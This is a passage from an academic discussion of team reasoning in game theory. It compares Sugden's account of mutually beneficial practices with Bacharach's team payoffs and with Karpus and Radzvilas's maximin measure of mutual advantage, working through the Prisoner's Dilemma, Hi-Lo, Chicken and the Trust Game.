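Sugden's account differs from Bacharach's in requiring assurance, even where they agree on the best profile. In Sugden's Dilemma Game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets −1 and the defector gets 2. Joint cooperation is the only mutually beneficial practice, and it also has the highest total payoff.

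Suppose Row identifies with the pair and wants the sum of their payoffs to be as high as possible. Her cooperation raises the total by 1 whether Column cooperates (from 1 to 2) or defects (from 0 to 1), so a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind should cooperate however likely Column is to defect. If there is a 95% chance that Column defects, Row can expect −0.9 from cooperating and 0.1 from defecting. By cooperating, she gives up 1 so that Column can gain 2, and Column will probably do nothing in return.

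Under Sugden's schema, Row has no such obligation. She lacks reason to believe that Column will cooperate or that Column endorses the schema, so two of the premises fail. Sugden thinks any theory of cooperation for mutual benefit has to give reciprocity a role like this. Bacharach has a reasonable answer, since he wanted to explain experiments in which some people cooperate and then discover that their partners have defected. With other team payoffs, his team reasoner also cooperates only if her partner is likely enough to cooperate.

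Sugden's account is less definite than Bacharach's when a player is only partly confident in her partner. Bacharach's formula gives a threshold for that confidence once the team payoffs are known. Sugden asks for "adequate assurance" but attaches no probability to it, and Gold points out that Sugden's team reasoners do not maximize expected utility under uncertainty. A player who follows Sugden's account and is 80% confident in her partner therefore has to decide for herself whether that is enough.

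### Practices that are less than optimal

The schema doesn't include a step where the players search for the best profile. Sugden left that step out on purpose, with conventions like the rules of the road in mind. A driver who knows who gives way to whom can see that these rules benefit her and the others, but she couldn't have worked them out by thinking about the best way to manage traffic.

Sugden imagines a road network with a million users, all of whom follow a priority rule that works well. Traffic engineers then show that another rule would be slightly better for everybody. Perhaps 999,999 of the drivers could even make themselves better off by switching together, whatever the remaining driver did. The existing practice can still meet the subgroup condition, because the condition takes the subgroup's own participation in the existing rule as given. If 999,999 drivers follow that rule,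 at least some of them are worse off if the last one ignores it, so they benefit from her participation.

This also explains why the schema does not recommend the better rule. Even if everyone has reason to believe that it would be a mutually beneficial practice, nobody has reason to believe that the others will follow it. A driver who adopted it alone could cause an accident. Sugden would presumably not object if the authorities announced a change, because the announcement would give people new expectations.

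The same reasoning has a less comfortable result in Hi-Lo, where (Lo, Lo) qualifies alongside (Hi, Hi). (Lo, Lo) would still qualify if the players could randomize. If a match on Hi pays *h* and a match on Lo pays *l*, the maximin payoff becomes *hl*/(*h* + *l*), which is less than *l*. Under the schema, if two players have reason to expect Lo from each other and the other premises hold, each should play Lo. The escape clause in the schema's conclusion doesn't change this, because a player who switches to Hi alone leaves both players with nothing.

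Sugden accepts that Hi is the uniquely rational choice for team reasoners who pursue a common payoff in this game, and that Bacharach's theory explains it well. He doubts whether the explanation extends to less transparent games, citing experiments in which people coordinate well in some games and badly in others. This is a fair argument against relying on calculation everywhere, but a less persuasive one for having no ranking at all. A person can recognize that Hi is better for everyone and still play Lo when she expects others to do so. The ranking would matter when expectations are weak or when the players can change them.

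The lack of a ranking matters most when there is no practice to follow. Two strangers playing Hi-Lo for the first time may know that both matches are mutually beneficial, but this gives neither player reason to expect Hi or Lo. The second premise then fails for both profiles, and the schema gives no reason to prefer either. Sugden can reply that most cooperation takes place in societies with a long history, where people have observed others in similar situations. This reply is more convincing for the road user than for somebody facing a new kind of problem with an unfamiliar partner.

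### How the gains are divided

The definition also requires only that every member gets some benefit, however unequal the shares. Suppose two people can divide £100 if they independently name the same division, and get nothing if they don't. Each has a maximin payoff of 0. An even split is a mutually beneficial practice, but so is giving £99 to one player and £1 to the other. Adding up the pounds doesn't distinguish these divisions either, though Bacharach could choose a team payoff that does.

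Sugden acknowledges the gap. He suggests that one could add a minimum standard of fairness, but he does not specify one. He argues against requiring perfect fairness, because people who could cooperate only in practices that were perfectly fair by a criterion everyone endorsed would have to give up many practices that benefit all of them. This seems right, but it leaves open where the minimum should be and whether a member who gets £1 out of £100 would fall below it.

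In his later work on markets, Sugden gives a partly psychological answer. He argues that people will go on accepting a market economy if they can expect to keep benefiting from it, and that the baseline for these benefits evolves over time and has no justification in abstract principles of fairness. Mitrouchev, in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, a review of the 2018 book, traces this to the tension Sugden sees between a fair starting point and the way real markets work. Because markets can leave some people with large, undeserved losses, Sugden thinks some form of social insurance is typically necessary if everyone is to keep expecting to benefit. Guala (2020) replies that this leaves the amount of insurance open. Mutual advantage by itself seems to justify only a minimal level, and Guala expects people's expectations and collective bargaining power to produce much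 more redistribution than that.

### The Principle of Mutual Benefit

The 2018 book also replaces the schema with a moral rule, the Principle of Mutual Benefit. It applies when a person joins others in a voluntary interaction. As long as the others follow the principle too, she should act so that they can get what people normally expect from such an interaction. Sugden recommends the rule to his fellow citizens because he thinks accepting it is in their common interest.

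Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2022), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, give a formal version, which they illustrate with a taxi ride. A passenger signals, and a driver decides whether to stop. During the ride the driver can be courteous or rude, and at the end the passenger can tip or not. Suppose everybody knows that drivers are almost always courteous and that passengers almost always tip them, so that this is the practice for taxi rides. A passenger whose driver is courteous then ought to tip, even if she will never see the driver again. She has no such duty if the driver is rude. Neither had a duty to start the ride.

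The 2014 definition identifies benefit by comparing the players' payoffs with maximin, whereas the principle makes no reference to payoffs or preferences. If a person chose to enter when she could have stayed out, knowing what would almost certainly follow, Isoni and colleagues infer that she benefits. Sugden wanted an account of benefit that did not depend on payoffs because his work in behavioural economics had persuaded him that people often lack coherent preferences that stay the same across contexts, in which case there may be no stable payoffs to write in the table.

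The requirement that people enter voluntarily excludes the robbery. In the formal version, each person must have an outside option that does not depend on what the others decide, and nobody can use threats or promises to bring her in. A passer-by with a gun pointed at her has no such option, so the principle does not require her to hand over her wallet, however common robbery is. But the principle also covers fewer situations than the schema. The schema can apply to the snowdrift game as it stands, but the principle cannot, because the drivers didn't choose to get stuck together and the game has no stage at which they can agree to dig or stay out.

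The principle also depends less on what other people think. In 2014 Sugden insisted that each player needs reason to believe that the others endorse the same way of reasoning, but Isoni and colleagues state that the principle takes no account of the intentions behind anyone's behaviour. The passenger owes the courteous driver a tip whether the driver acted from goodwill or from fear of a complaint. The principle is therefore close to the simpler rule that Sugden had earlier rejected, although he still thinks that people who follow the principle can intend to benefit together.

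Mitrouchev objects that the book argues for the value of mutual benefit without showing that economic transactions are actually about it. Isoni and colleagues take up that question by testing the principle as a hypothesis about behaviour in a laboratory market. Like the schema, the principle applies only where people already know what to expect. If an interaction has no established practice, the principle leaves participants free to do as they like.

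## Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage

Sugden's definition separates profiles that benefit everybody from profiles that don't, but it does not measure the size of the benefit. Karpus and Radzvilas add such a measure and define the team's goal as maximizing it.

They first put each player's gains on a scale of her own. Let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s payoff from the profile *s*, let *r*ᵢ be her reference point, the payoff from which her gains start, and let *b*ᵢ be her payoff from the outcome she likes best in the whole game. Her individual advantage from *s* is

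*a*ᵢ(*s*) = (*u*ᵢ(*s*) − *r*ᵢ) / (*b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ).

This is 0 at her reference point, 1 (or 100%) at her best outcome, and negative if she ends up below her reference point. The mutual advantage of *s* is the smallest individual advantage that any player gets from it:

*M*(*s*) = min {*a*₁(*s*), …, *a*ₙ(*s*)}.

The team picks the profile with the highest mutual advantage among those that give every player at least her maximin payoff. If Row can guarantee herself 90% of her possible gain, for example, the team cannot pick a profile that gives her only 80%. At least one profile always qualifies, because if all the players use their maximin strategies, nobody gets less than her maximin payoff.

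Suppose both players have a reference point of 0 and a best payoff of 100, and a profile gives the first player 30 and the second 20. The profile's mutual advantage is 20 units, because that is the most that both players gain. The remaining 10 units benefit only the first player. Raising the first player's payoff from 30 to 90 would leave the mutual advantage at 20, while raising the second player's from 20 to 25 would increase it to 25.

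In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, if each player's reference point is her payoff of 1 from joint defection, joint cooperation gives each player an advantage of (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 50%. A lone defection gives the defector 100% and her partner −50%, so its mutual advantage is −50%, and the team cooperates. The rescaling that changed which profile had the highest sum does not affect this result. With Row's payoffs tripled and 1 added to Column's, Row's advantage from joint cooperation is (6 − 3)/(9 − 3) and Column's is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), both still 50%.

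Karpus and Radzvilas first used a simpler measure, in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests* (2014), which counted ranks instead of payoffs. A player's worst outcome has rank 0, the next has rank 1, and so on, and her advantage is the number of ranks by which an outcome exceeds her maximin payoff. Suppose (U, L) gives Row 5 and Column 2, (U, R) gives them 1 and 0, (D, L) gives 0 and 1, and (D, R) gives 4 and 10. Each player's maximin payoff is 1, which has rank 1. (U, L) is two ranks above that for Row and one for Column, while (D, R) is one rank above it for Row and two for Column. The smaller advantage is one rank in both outcomes, so they tie. Yet (D, R) gives Row most of what she could get and Column her highest payoff, while (U, L) gives Column very little. When Karpus and Radzvilas put each player's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100, the smaller gain was 10 units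 in (U, L) and 60 in (D, R). Their later formula keeps this scale and drops the ranks. This seems right, since a count of ranks depends on how many other outcomes happen to lie in between.

### Three reference points

The formula does not specify *r*ᵢ, and Karpus and Radzvilas consider three candidates. The simplest is a player's worst payoff anywhere in the game. The second is her worst payoff among the rationalizable outcomes, which are those that best-response reasoning allows. In a two-player game, one finds these by repeatedly deleting every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, until no such strategy remains. The third is Sugden's baseline, the maximin payoff.

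In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all three reference points lead to cooperation. Joint defection is the only rationalizable outcome, so the worst rationalizable payoff is 1. The maximin payoff is also 1. Measured from the worst payoff in the game, which is 0, joint cooperation has a mutual advantage of 67% and joint defection has one of 33%. Calling joint defection mutually advantageous is a little odd, but the team still cooperates.

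Karpus and Radzvilas constructed a game they call High Maximin, in which the choice of reference point does matter. Row gets 9 from playing D whatever Column does, so her maximin payoff is 9, while Column's is 0. Each of the four strategies is a best response to some strategy of the other player, so every outcome is rationalizable, and the worst rationalizable payoff is 0 for both players.

| Profile | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Advantages from the worst rationalizable payoffs (0, 0) | Smaller of the two | Advantages from the maximin payoffs (9, 0) | Smaller of the two |
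|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | 10, 1 | 100%, 10% | 10% | 100%, 10% | 10% |
| (U, R) | 0, 0 | 0%, 0% | 0% | −900%, 0% | −900% |
| (D, L) | 9, 0 | 90%, 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| (D, R) | 9, 10 | 90%, 100% | 90% | 0%, 100% | 0% |

The team picks (D, R) if gains are measured from each player's worst rationalizable payoff, but (U, L) if they are measured from each player's maximin payoff. Compared with (D, R), (U, L) raises Row's payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers Column's from 10 to 1. This choice looks worse if the players can randomize. Column can then guarantee herself 10/11, so (U, L) gives her only 1% of her possible gain, yet the maximin reference point still selects it.

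Karpus and Radzvilas use the worst rationalizable payoff in their own examples, and they take High Maximin to show that a maximin payoff close to a player's best can be part of a good solution. (D, R) gives both players at least 90% of what they could hope for, so this is persuasive if the question is how well they do. It is less persuasive if the question is what they gain by acting together, because Row could have had her 9 without Column's help.

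Threats provide a better argument for the rationalizable reference point. Suppose two players have to match. A match on A gives Row 10 and Column 8, a match on B gives them 7 and 10, and a mismatch gives both 0. If nobody randomizes, all three reference points are 0, and the team picks A, which has a mutual advantage of 80% against 70% for B. Now suppose Column can also harm Row, which leaves Row with −90 and Column with −1, whatever Row does. Column would never do this, but Row's worst payoff and her maximin payoff both fall to −90, because she cannot prevent it. Measured from −90, B gives Row 97% of her possible gain, so the team switches to B, which Column prefers. The rationalizable reference point stays at 0, because harming Row is never a best response. Maximin let a robbery count as mutually beneficial for much the same reason.

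Karpus and Radzvilas offer two justifications for letting best-response reasoning set the baseline for a different kind of reasoning. One is that players may start with best-response reasoning and, when it fails to give them one answer, turn to mutual advantage. They would then judge every outcome against what they already expected. The other is that a reference point is a personal threshold, which a person can reasonably set by thinking as an individual. The first justification suits Hi-Lo better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where best-response reasoning gives one answer, although Karpus and Radzvilas suggest that players may look further because that answer is bad for both of them.

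### The zero-one rule

The formula requires no exchange rate between payoffs, but it does compare the players' gains, since it treats 10% of Row's possible gain as equal to 10% of Column's. Karpus and Radzvilas accept this, and argue that the formula compares how far a profile advances each player's interests within the game, and that the players can make this comparison without knowing anything about each other's well-being.

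In his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), Radzvilas defends the comparison with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman thinks the only legitimate way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst prospect the value 0 and her best the value 1. He argues that if neither person's preferences are satisfied to any extent, one person's cannot be less satisfied than the other's, and that anyone who disagrees must be thinking of something besides preferences, such as welfare.

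Binmore asks why the same scale should apply to both Adam, to whom the difference between the best and worst options seems enormous, and Eve, who is jaded and finds the best option only slightly less dull than the worst. Radzvilas, following Hausman, replies that this objection assumes we can compare how much is at stake for each of them, whereas the measure is meant for cases where we can't.

But Hausman's scale differs from Karpus and Radzvilas's. His runs from the worst to the best of everything a person can conceive of, and he says explicitly that he does not propose assigning 0 and 1 to the worst and best options in a single decision. A trivial game would cover only a tiny part of each player's range on his scale, whereas every game covers the whole range on theirs, so winning a biscuit may count for as much for one player as keeping her house does for the other. Radzvilas says the measure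 could use Hausman's scale instead, but it would then show how good an outcome is in the context of the players' whole lives, which is not what he and Karpus want to know.

When the players' payoffs can be compared, Karpus and Radzvilas would first rescale the individual advantages to reflect the comparison. This can hurt the player with more at stake. Suppose the difference between the best and worst outcomes is worth ten times as much to Adam as to Eve. One plan gives Eve everything she wants and Adam 10% of what he wants. A second plan gives Eve 90% and Adam 100%. The original measure compares the smaller advantage in each plan, so it selects the second, by 90% to 10%. After rescaling, the first plan is worth 1 to each player, and the second is worth 0.9 to Eve and 10 to Adam, so the team picks the first. Adding the rescaled payoffs would favour the second, by 10.9 to 2. Somebody who shares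 Binmore's worry about Adam therefore has more reason to add payoffs than to take the minimum of rescaled ones.

The scale also depends on the players' attitudes to risk, because payoffs represent preferences among gambles. In the earlier example, two people can divide £100 if they name the same division. If each person's payoff is proportional to the money she gets, the measure selects an even split, which fills a gap that Sugden left. But suppose Row's payoff is instead the square root of her money, so that she would accept £25 for certain in place of an even chance of £100. Then £38 gives her 62% of her possible gain and £62 gives Column the same percentage, so the measure selects that division. Row gets £12 less than in an even split because she is cautious about gambles, even though the game involves none.

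Raising one player's best possible payoff has the opposite effect. Karpus and Radzvilas discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row would get 5 instead of 3 from defecting alone. Joint cooperation now gives Row only 25% of her possible gain, while Column still gets 50%. They report that the measure selects joint cooperation here too, which is correct if the players cannot randomize. If they can, the team does better by this measure when Column always cooperates and Row defects with probability 1/7, which gives each of them 36%. Column's expected payoff falls from 2 to about 1.7 only because Row's best possible payoff is higher.

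### Ties, added options and indifferent players

If one profile is better than another for every player, it gives every player a higher individual advantage, so the smallest individual advantage is also higher. The team will therefore never choose a profile if another would make everyone better off. This property is weak Pareto efficiency, which is weaker than Bacharach's Paretian condition. In High Maximin with the rationalizable reference point, suppose Row plays D and Column randomizes, playing L with a probability of up to 1/10. Row gets 9 in any case, and Column's expected payoff is between 9 and 10. Row's advantage of 90% is never larger than Column's, so all these profiles tie with (D, R), though they are worse for Column and no better for Row.

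Karpus and Radzvilas point out that this need not stop Row and Column from coordinating, because Row has only one thing to do and Column can choose for herself. But Column would then choose R because it is better for her, not because it is better for the team. Such ties can also arise without randomization. Radzvilas gives an example in which two players get nothing unless they match, and the three possible matches give payoffs of (10, 8), (8, 10) and (8, 9). All three have a mutual advantage of 80%, so the team is indifferent even between (8, 10) and (8, 9).

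In 2014 Karpus and Radzvilas defended this indifference by arguing that a finer ranking would bring in other motives, such as benevolence. It is hard to see why a team would need benevolence to prefer (8, 10) to (8, 9), since nobody has to give anything up. The measure could break ties by comparing the next-smallest advantage, which would satisfy the Paretian condition and keep the rest of the theory. It would still conflict with Harsanyi's premise that the team obeys expected utility theory, because the team would still maximize the smallest expected gain.

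Adding an option to the game can also change the team's choice between existing profiles, even if nobody would use the new option. In the earlier game without the threat, a match on A pays (10, 8) and a match on B pays (7, 10). Suppose Row becomes able to make Column a gift that would give Column 20 and leave Row with −1, whatever Column does. Column's best payoff rises from 10 to 20, so A now gives her only 40% of her possible gain, and B gives her 50%. The team switches from A to B, which lowers Row's payoff from 10 to 7.

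Relative utilitarianism had a similar problem. Karpus and Radzvilas suggest ignoring all outcomes that are not rationalizable, both when setting the scale and when choosing a profile. The gift then makes no difference. But this leaves only joint defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither player can gain anything, and the theory can no longer recommend cooperation in the game that makes it most interesting.

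The formula also can't be applied to a player who doesn't care what happens. Her best payoff equals her reference point, so she has no possible gain, and Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that nothing is mutually advantageous for a team that includes her. They think this is reasonable, since she has no motive to look for a solution. The others can still form a smaller team and treat her choice as given. However, the result is very sensitive to small differences, because a player with even the faintest preference about the outcome has as much influence on the team's choice as anybody else, and if she loses that preference there can be no team that includes her.

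### The connection with bargaining theory

Karpus and Radzvilas's measure resembles a solution from bargaining theory that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Their solution is an efficient agreement at which every party gets the same share of her largest possible gain. If a game has such a profile, the measure selects it too, because any profile with a higher mutual advantage would have to give both players more, which is impossible if the agreement is efficient. A game with only a few profiles may have no efficient profile with equal shares. In the matching game above, neither A nor B gives equal shares, but the measure still selects A.

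The theories also differ in the baseline from which they measure gains. Bargaining theory normally uses a single outcome, the one that results if the parties fail to agree. According to Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater's theory of virtual bargaining, people play what they would agree to if they could talk. The main objection to this theory in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) is that a game with several equilibria may have no unique point of disagreement. Karpus and Radzvilas need only a reference point for each player, and these need not belong to the same outcome. In the game from their 2014 paper, each player's maximin payoff is 1, but no profile in the table gives 1 to both.

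Nash's product of gains does not have the problem with gifts, because it does not use the players' best payoffs. If disagreement leaves both players with 0, the product is 80 for A and 70 for B, with or without the gift. A theorist can therefore avoid an exchange rate without using a scale that depends on each player's best payoff.

The philosopher David Gauthier came closest to the formula itself. In the 1980s he proposed that rational bargainers should minimize the largest relative concession, where a player's relative concession is

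(*b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ(*s*)) / (*b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ).

A player's concession equals 1 minus her individual advantage, so minimizing the largest concession is the same as maximizing the smallest advantage. Gauthier later called the principle maximin proportionate gain. Moehler (2016) writes in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism* that by 2013 Gauthier had stopped trying to derive it from the standard theory of rational choice, and agrees that this cannot be done. *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as saying that a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace the orthodox one.

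Karpus and Radzvilas acknowledge the connection to Gauthier in a footnote. They note that he did not specify the thresholds below which people refuse to cooperate, and that he hinted at a justification from social morality, whereas their players are trying to resolve a game in a way that benefits them all. So their contribution is less the formula itself than using it as a team goal and proposing specific reference points.

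Radzvilas's thesis also develops an alternative for people who do not reason as a team. His hypothetical bargainers ask what they would agree to, but they remain self-interested, and *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games* adds that such a bargainer will break an agreement if doing so benefits her. Only Nash equilibria can therefore serve as agreements. Radzvilas discards any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one, then selects the equilibrium at which the players' shortfalls from their best outcomes are closest to equal. In his example with three matches, the players fall short by 0% and 20% at (10, 8), 20% and 0% at (8, 10), and 20% and 10% at (8, 9). The solution is therefore (8, 9), even though (8, 10) is better for Column and no worse for Row.

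This solution is more stable than the team's, because nobody wants to deviate from it, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leads to joint defection. Radzvilas came to it partly out of a worry that team reasoners who are indifferent between (10, 8) and (8, 10) must have changed their motives, since as individuals they disagree about which is better. In *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, Radzvilas and Karpus (2021) later argued against interpreting team reasoning as a change in the players' payoffs.

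### Is it still Sugden's idea?

Karpus and Radzvilas describe their definition as broadly in line with Sugden's, with a few differences, one of which is in the basic form of the theory. Sugden wants team members to "aim to achieve their common interests, not to maximise a common utility function". Karpus and Radzvilas assign every profile a number for its mutual advantage, and the team maximizes that number, so it could serve as *U* in Gold and Sugden's premises just as a sum could. Sugden also argues that any function that assigns a value to every profile in a wide range of games must involve comparisons between people. Karpus and Radzvilas's measure makes such comparisons through the zero-one rule.

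One could reply that Sugden's real objection to maximizing is that it may require some members to bear losses so that others can gain more. The measure does not allow this, because one player's gain cannot make up for a fall in the smallest advantage. In Sugden's Trust Game, A can send an investment that B may return or keep. If keeping it is worth 6 to B, then keeping gives the larger total payoff. But measured from the maximin payoffs of 0, keeping gives A −50%, while returning gives A 100% and B 33%, so the team prefers returning to the other outcomes in the game. In the snowdrift game, the smallest advantage is 50% if all three drivers dig and 25% if two of them do, so the measure picks out the equal division of labour that Sugden's subgroup condition was meant to capture. However, it still assigns some mutual advantage to the outcome in which two drivers dig, although Sugden denies that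 the benefit is mutual.

Karpus and Radzvilas also differ from Sugden in their choice of reference point. In High Maximin, Sugden would not call (D, R) a mutually beneficial practice, because Row gets only her maximin payoff and he requires more. Only (U, L) would qualify, and Karpus and Radzvilas's preferred reference point leads them to reject it. Sugden had also objected to using the outcome of individual reasoning as a benchmark. In his example, a baker can foresee that a self-interested customer will pay for the loaf. If best-response reasoning includes this foresight, trade is the only outcome it allows, so each party's reference point equals her best payoff. An ordinary purchase then has no mutual advantage, whereas it has 100% if the reference point is maximin.

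The measure never selects (Lo, Lo) in Hi-Lo, even when the players firmly expect Lo from each other. Karpus and Radzvilas prefer to settle which profiles are best before asking how people coordinate on one of them. They consider a larger game with two Hi options, where a match on either Hi pays each player 10, a match on Lo pays 9, and a mismatch pays nothing. The measure selects both Hi matches. But if the players cannot tell the Hi options apart, choosing Hi will produce a match only half the time, for an expected payoff of 5, so they would do better with Lo. The measure could account for this by halving the mutual advantage of each Hi match, which gives 50% against 90% for Lo. Karpus and Radzvilas decide against this adjustment in general, because something unrelated to the payoffs, such as a star printed next to one of the Hi options, might help the players coordinate on it.

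Sugden would instead start with what people already expect of each other. His theory could still use the measure where there are no such expectations, as when two strangers face Hi-Lo for the first time. The measure would then be a way of choosing among mutually beneficial practices, a more modest role than Karpus and Radzvilas intend for it.

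## Games in which the definitions prescribe different actions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a team cooperates whether it maximizes total payoff, follows Sugden, or maximizes mutual advantage. Changing a single payoff can make these goals prescribe different actions. This comparison assumes that a team maximizing total payoff weights each player's payoff equally, and that a team maximizing mutual advantage measures gains from the worst payoff that best-response reasoning allows, as Karpus and Radzvilas do.

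It also matters whether the players can randomize. Karpus and Radzvilas give results both with and without randomization, and note that theorists disagree about whether it makes sense in a game played only once. A team that maximizes total payoff never needs to randomize, because a lottery over profiles cannot have a higher expected total than the best profile in it.

### A sacrifice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

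Suppose Row gets 5 instead of 3 when she defects and Column cooperates. With Row listed first, the payoffs are (2, 2) for (C, C), (0, 3) for (C, D), (5, 0) for (D, C) and (1, 1) for (D, D), so the totals are 4, 3, 5 and 2. A team that maximizes the sum therefore has Row defect and Column cooperate. Column gets 0, although she could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting.

Because of that guarantee, Sugden's test excludes (D, C). Each player's maximin payoff is 1, and only (C, C) gives both players more. The Paretian condition again excludes only (D, D), so it permits the sacrifice without requiring it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, considers this too permissive, because one can construct a team payoff to justify any Pareto-efficient profile. But Istrate grants that people sometimes act as a team in this way, as when parents make sacrifices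 for a child. Bacharach would probably see it as a strength that his theory can describe such parents.

(D, C) has the highest total only at some exchange rates between the players' payoffs. (C, C) has the highest total if a unit of Row's payoff counts for more than 1/2 and less than 2/3 as much as a unit of Column's. Relative utilitarianism rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which makes the rate 3/5. The total is then 2/5 + 2/3, or about 1.07, for (C, C) and 1 for (D, C), so the team chooses (C, C).

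A team that maximizes mutual advantage chooses (C, C) if the players cannot randomize. With both reference points at 1, the smaller of the two players' advantages is 25% at (C, C), −25% at (C, D) and −50% at (D, C).

If they can randomize, the team does better when Row occasionally defects, although Karpus and Radzvilas report (C, C) for that case too. To find the best probability, let Column always cooperate, and let Row cooperate with probability *p*. Row's expected payoff is 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*, and Column's is 2*p*. Their individual advantages are

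Row: (5 − 3*p* − 1)/4 = 1 − 3*p*/4

Column: (2*p* − 1)/2 = *p* − 1/2.

As *p* rises, Row's advantage falls and Column's grows, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at *p* = 6/7, where each player's advantage is 5/14, or about 36%. Row's expected payoff is then 17/7, or about 2.43, and Column's is 12/7, or about 1.71.

The result does not depend on the specific number 5. When players can randomize, joint cooperation remains the best profile only if it gives both players the same percentage of their possible gains, as it does in the original game. If the percentages differ, the player with the lower one can defect occasionally, which raises the lower percentage at the other player's expense.

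The measure still protects Column much better than the sum does. As Row's payoff from defecting alone grows, the probability that the measure assigns to her defecting approaches 1/4, and Column's expected payoff falls towards 1.5. A team that maximizes the sum has Column cooperate alone, for a payoff of 0, as soon as Row's payoff from defecting alone exceeds 4.

However, 12/7 is only Column's expected payoff. One time in seven, she cooperates while Row defects and gets 0. The requirement that nobody fall below her maximin payoff does not prevent this, because Karpus and Radzvilas apply it to expected payoffs. A goal meant to exclude sacrifices therefore allows a small chance of one. If every outcome that might occur had to meet the maximin condition, the team would return to (C, C).

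### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two players are on a collision course. Row can press on (U) or give way (D), and Column can press on (R) or give way (L). In Karpus and Radzvilas's version, the payoffs are (10, 1) for (U, L), (1, 10) for (D, R), (4, 4) for (D, L) and (0, 0) for (U, R).

(U, L) and (D, R) tie for the highest total at 11, compared with 8 for (D, L). Giving slightly more weight to Row's payoff breaks the tie in favour of (U, L), and giving more to Column's breaks it in favour of (D, R). No exchange rate makes (D, L) the best profile, because a unit of Row's payoff would have to count for less than half as much as a unit of Column's for (D, L) to beat (U, L), and more than twice as much for it to beat (D, R). Somebody who adds payoffs could choose a rate that leads to the compromise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here she would have to give up adding to reach (D, L).

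The other two accounts both select (D, L). A player who gives way is sure of at least 1. If the other presses on, she gets exactly 1, so she gains nothing by Sugden's test, like the player who backs down in Hawk-Dove. Only (D, L) gives both players more than 1. Best-response reasoning allows every outcome in this game, so the reference points are 0, and (D, L) has a mutual advantage of 40%, compared with 10% for each of the unequal profiles. The Paretian condition rules out only the collision.

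The sum has one practical attraction here, because the outcomes that maximize it, (U, L) and (D, R), are Nash equilibria. Column gets only 1 in (U, L), but she would get 0 if she pressed on too. In (D, L), either player could raise her payoff from 4 to 10 by pressing on alone, so a team that chooses (D, L) relies on both members not to do so. In the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, each presses on with probability 6/7 and expects a payoff of just 10/7.

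But a team that adds payoffs can't use the total to choose between the two tied profiles. Sugden points out that Bacharach's explanation of coordination fails when two profiles tie for best. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, leaves such games out, partly because team reasoning theorists have said little about them. Suppose each player picks one of the two best profiles at random and plays her part in it. Each then presses on half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each player expects (10 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4, or 3.75, which is less than the 4 each would get if both gave way.

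They can improve on this by choosing the probability with care. If nothing distinguishes the players, they may have to press on with the same probability *q*, and each then expects

10*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *q*)² = 4 + 3*q* − 7*q*².

Each player's expected payoff is highest at *q* = 3/14, where it is about 4.32. Each player gives way with probability 11/14, and they collide about 5% of the time. Since the total is twice each player's expected payoff, the same *q* is also best under the restriction for a team that adds payoffs. Istrate discusses strategies of this kind, which would be best if everyone adopted them, as a version of Kant's rule that one should act as one could wish everybody to act. The best common strategy is easy to calculate in Chicken, but Istrate proves that finding it in larger symmetric games is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.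 This matters for team reasoners because each has to find the plan by herself.

If the players can randomize, mutual advantage leads to the same probabilities without assuming that the players must act alike. The player who presses on more often has the higher expected payoff. If she presses on less often, the other player's expected payoff rises, so the smaller of the two payoffs is highest when the probabilities are equal. Each player then has an advantage of about 43%, compared with 40% at (D, L).

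Two teams with different goals would thus behave identically, but only while the players cannot tell their roles apart. If both players noticed that Row had arrived first, a team that adds payoffs could use this to settle on (U, L) and raise the total to 11, but a team that maximizes mutual advantage would have no reason to do so.

With a shared lottery, the two definitions would prescribe more similar actions. In a protocol that Istrate describes for a similar game, each player tosses a coin and tells the other how it landed. In Chicken, Row could press on if the coins match and Column could press on if they differ. Each player expects 5.5 and the total is always 11, so the plan satisfies a team that adds payoffs and also has a mutual advantage of 55%. Karpus and Radzvilas consider only players who randomize independently, which cannot produce this result.

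### The Trust Game and the Confidence Game

In Sugden's Trust Game, both players get 0 if A holds. If A sends, B can return, which gives each player 2, or keep, which gives A −1 and B 5. A team that adds payoffs is indifferent between returning and keeping, but any change in the exchange rate between the players' payoffs would break the tie. The Paretian condition excludes holding but does not rank returning against keeping. Returning is the only mutually beneficial practice, because each player's maximin payoff is 0 and A gets less than that if B keeps.

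The mutual advantage depends on which strategies best-response reasoning allows. If A sends, B gets more by keeping than by returning, but if A holds, B gets 0 either way. Returning is therefore not always worse, so it is allowed. Both of A's strategies are also allowed, because her best choice depends on what she expects B to do. This makes A's reference point −1 and B's 0. Returning gives A 100% of her possible gain and B 40%, keeping gives them 0% and 100%, and holding gives them 33% and 0%. Without randomization, the team has A send and B return.

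With randomization, B's 40% leaves room for improvement. If A sends and B returns with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* − 1 and B expects 5 − 3*q*. Their advantages are

A: (3*q* − 1 + 1)/3 = *q*

B: (5 − 3*q*)/5 = 1 − 3*q*/5.

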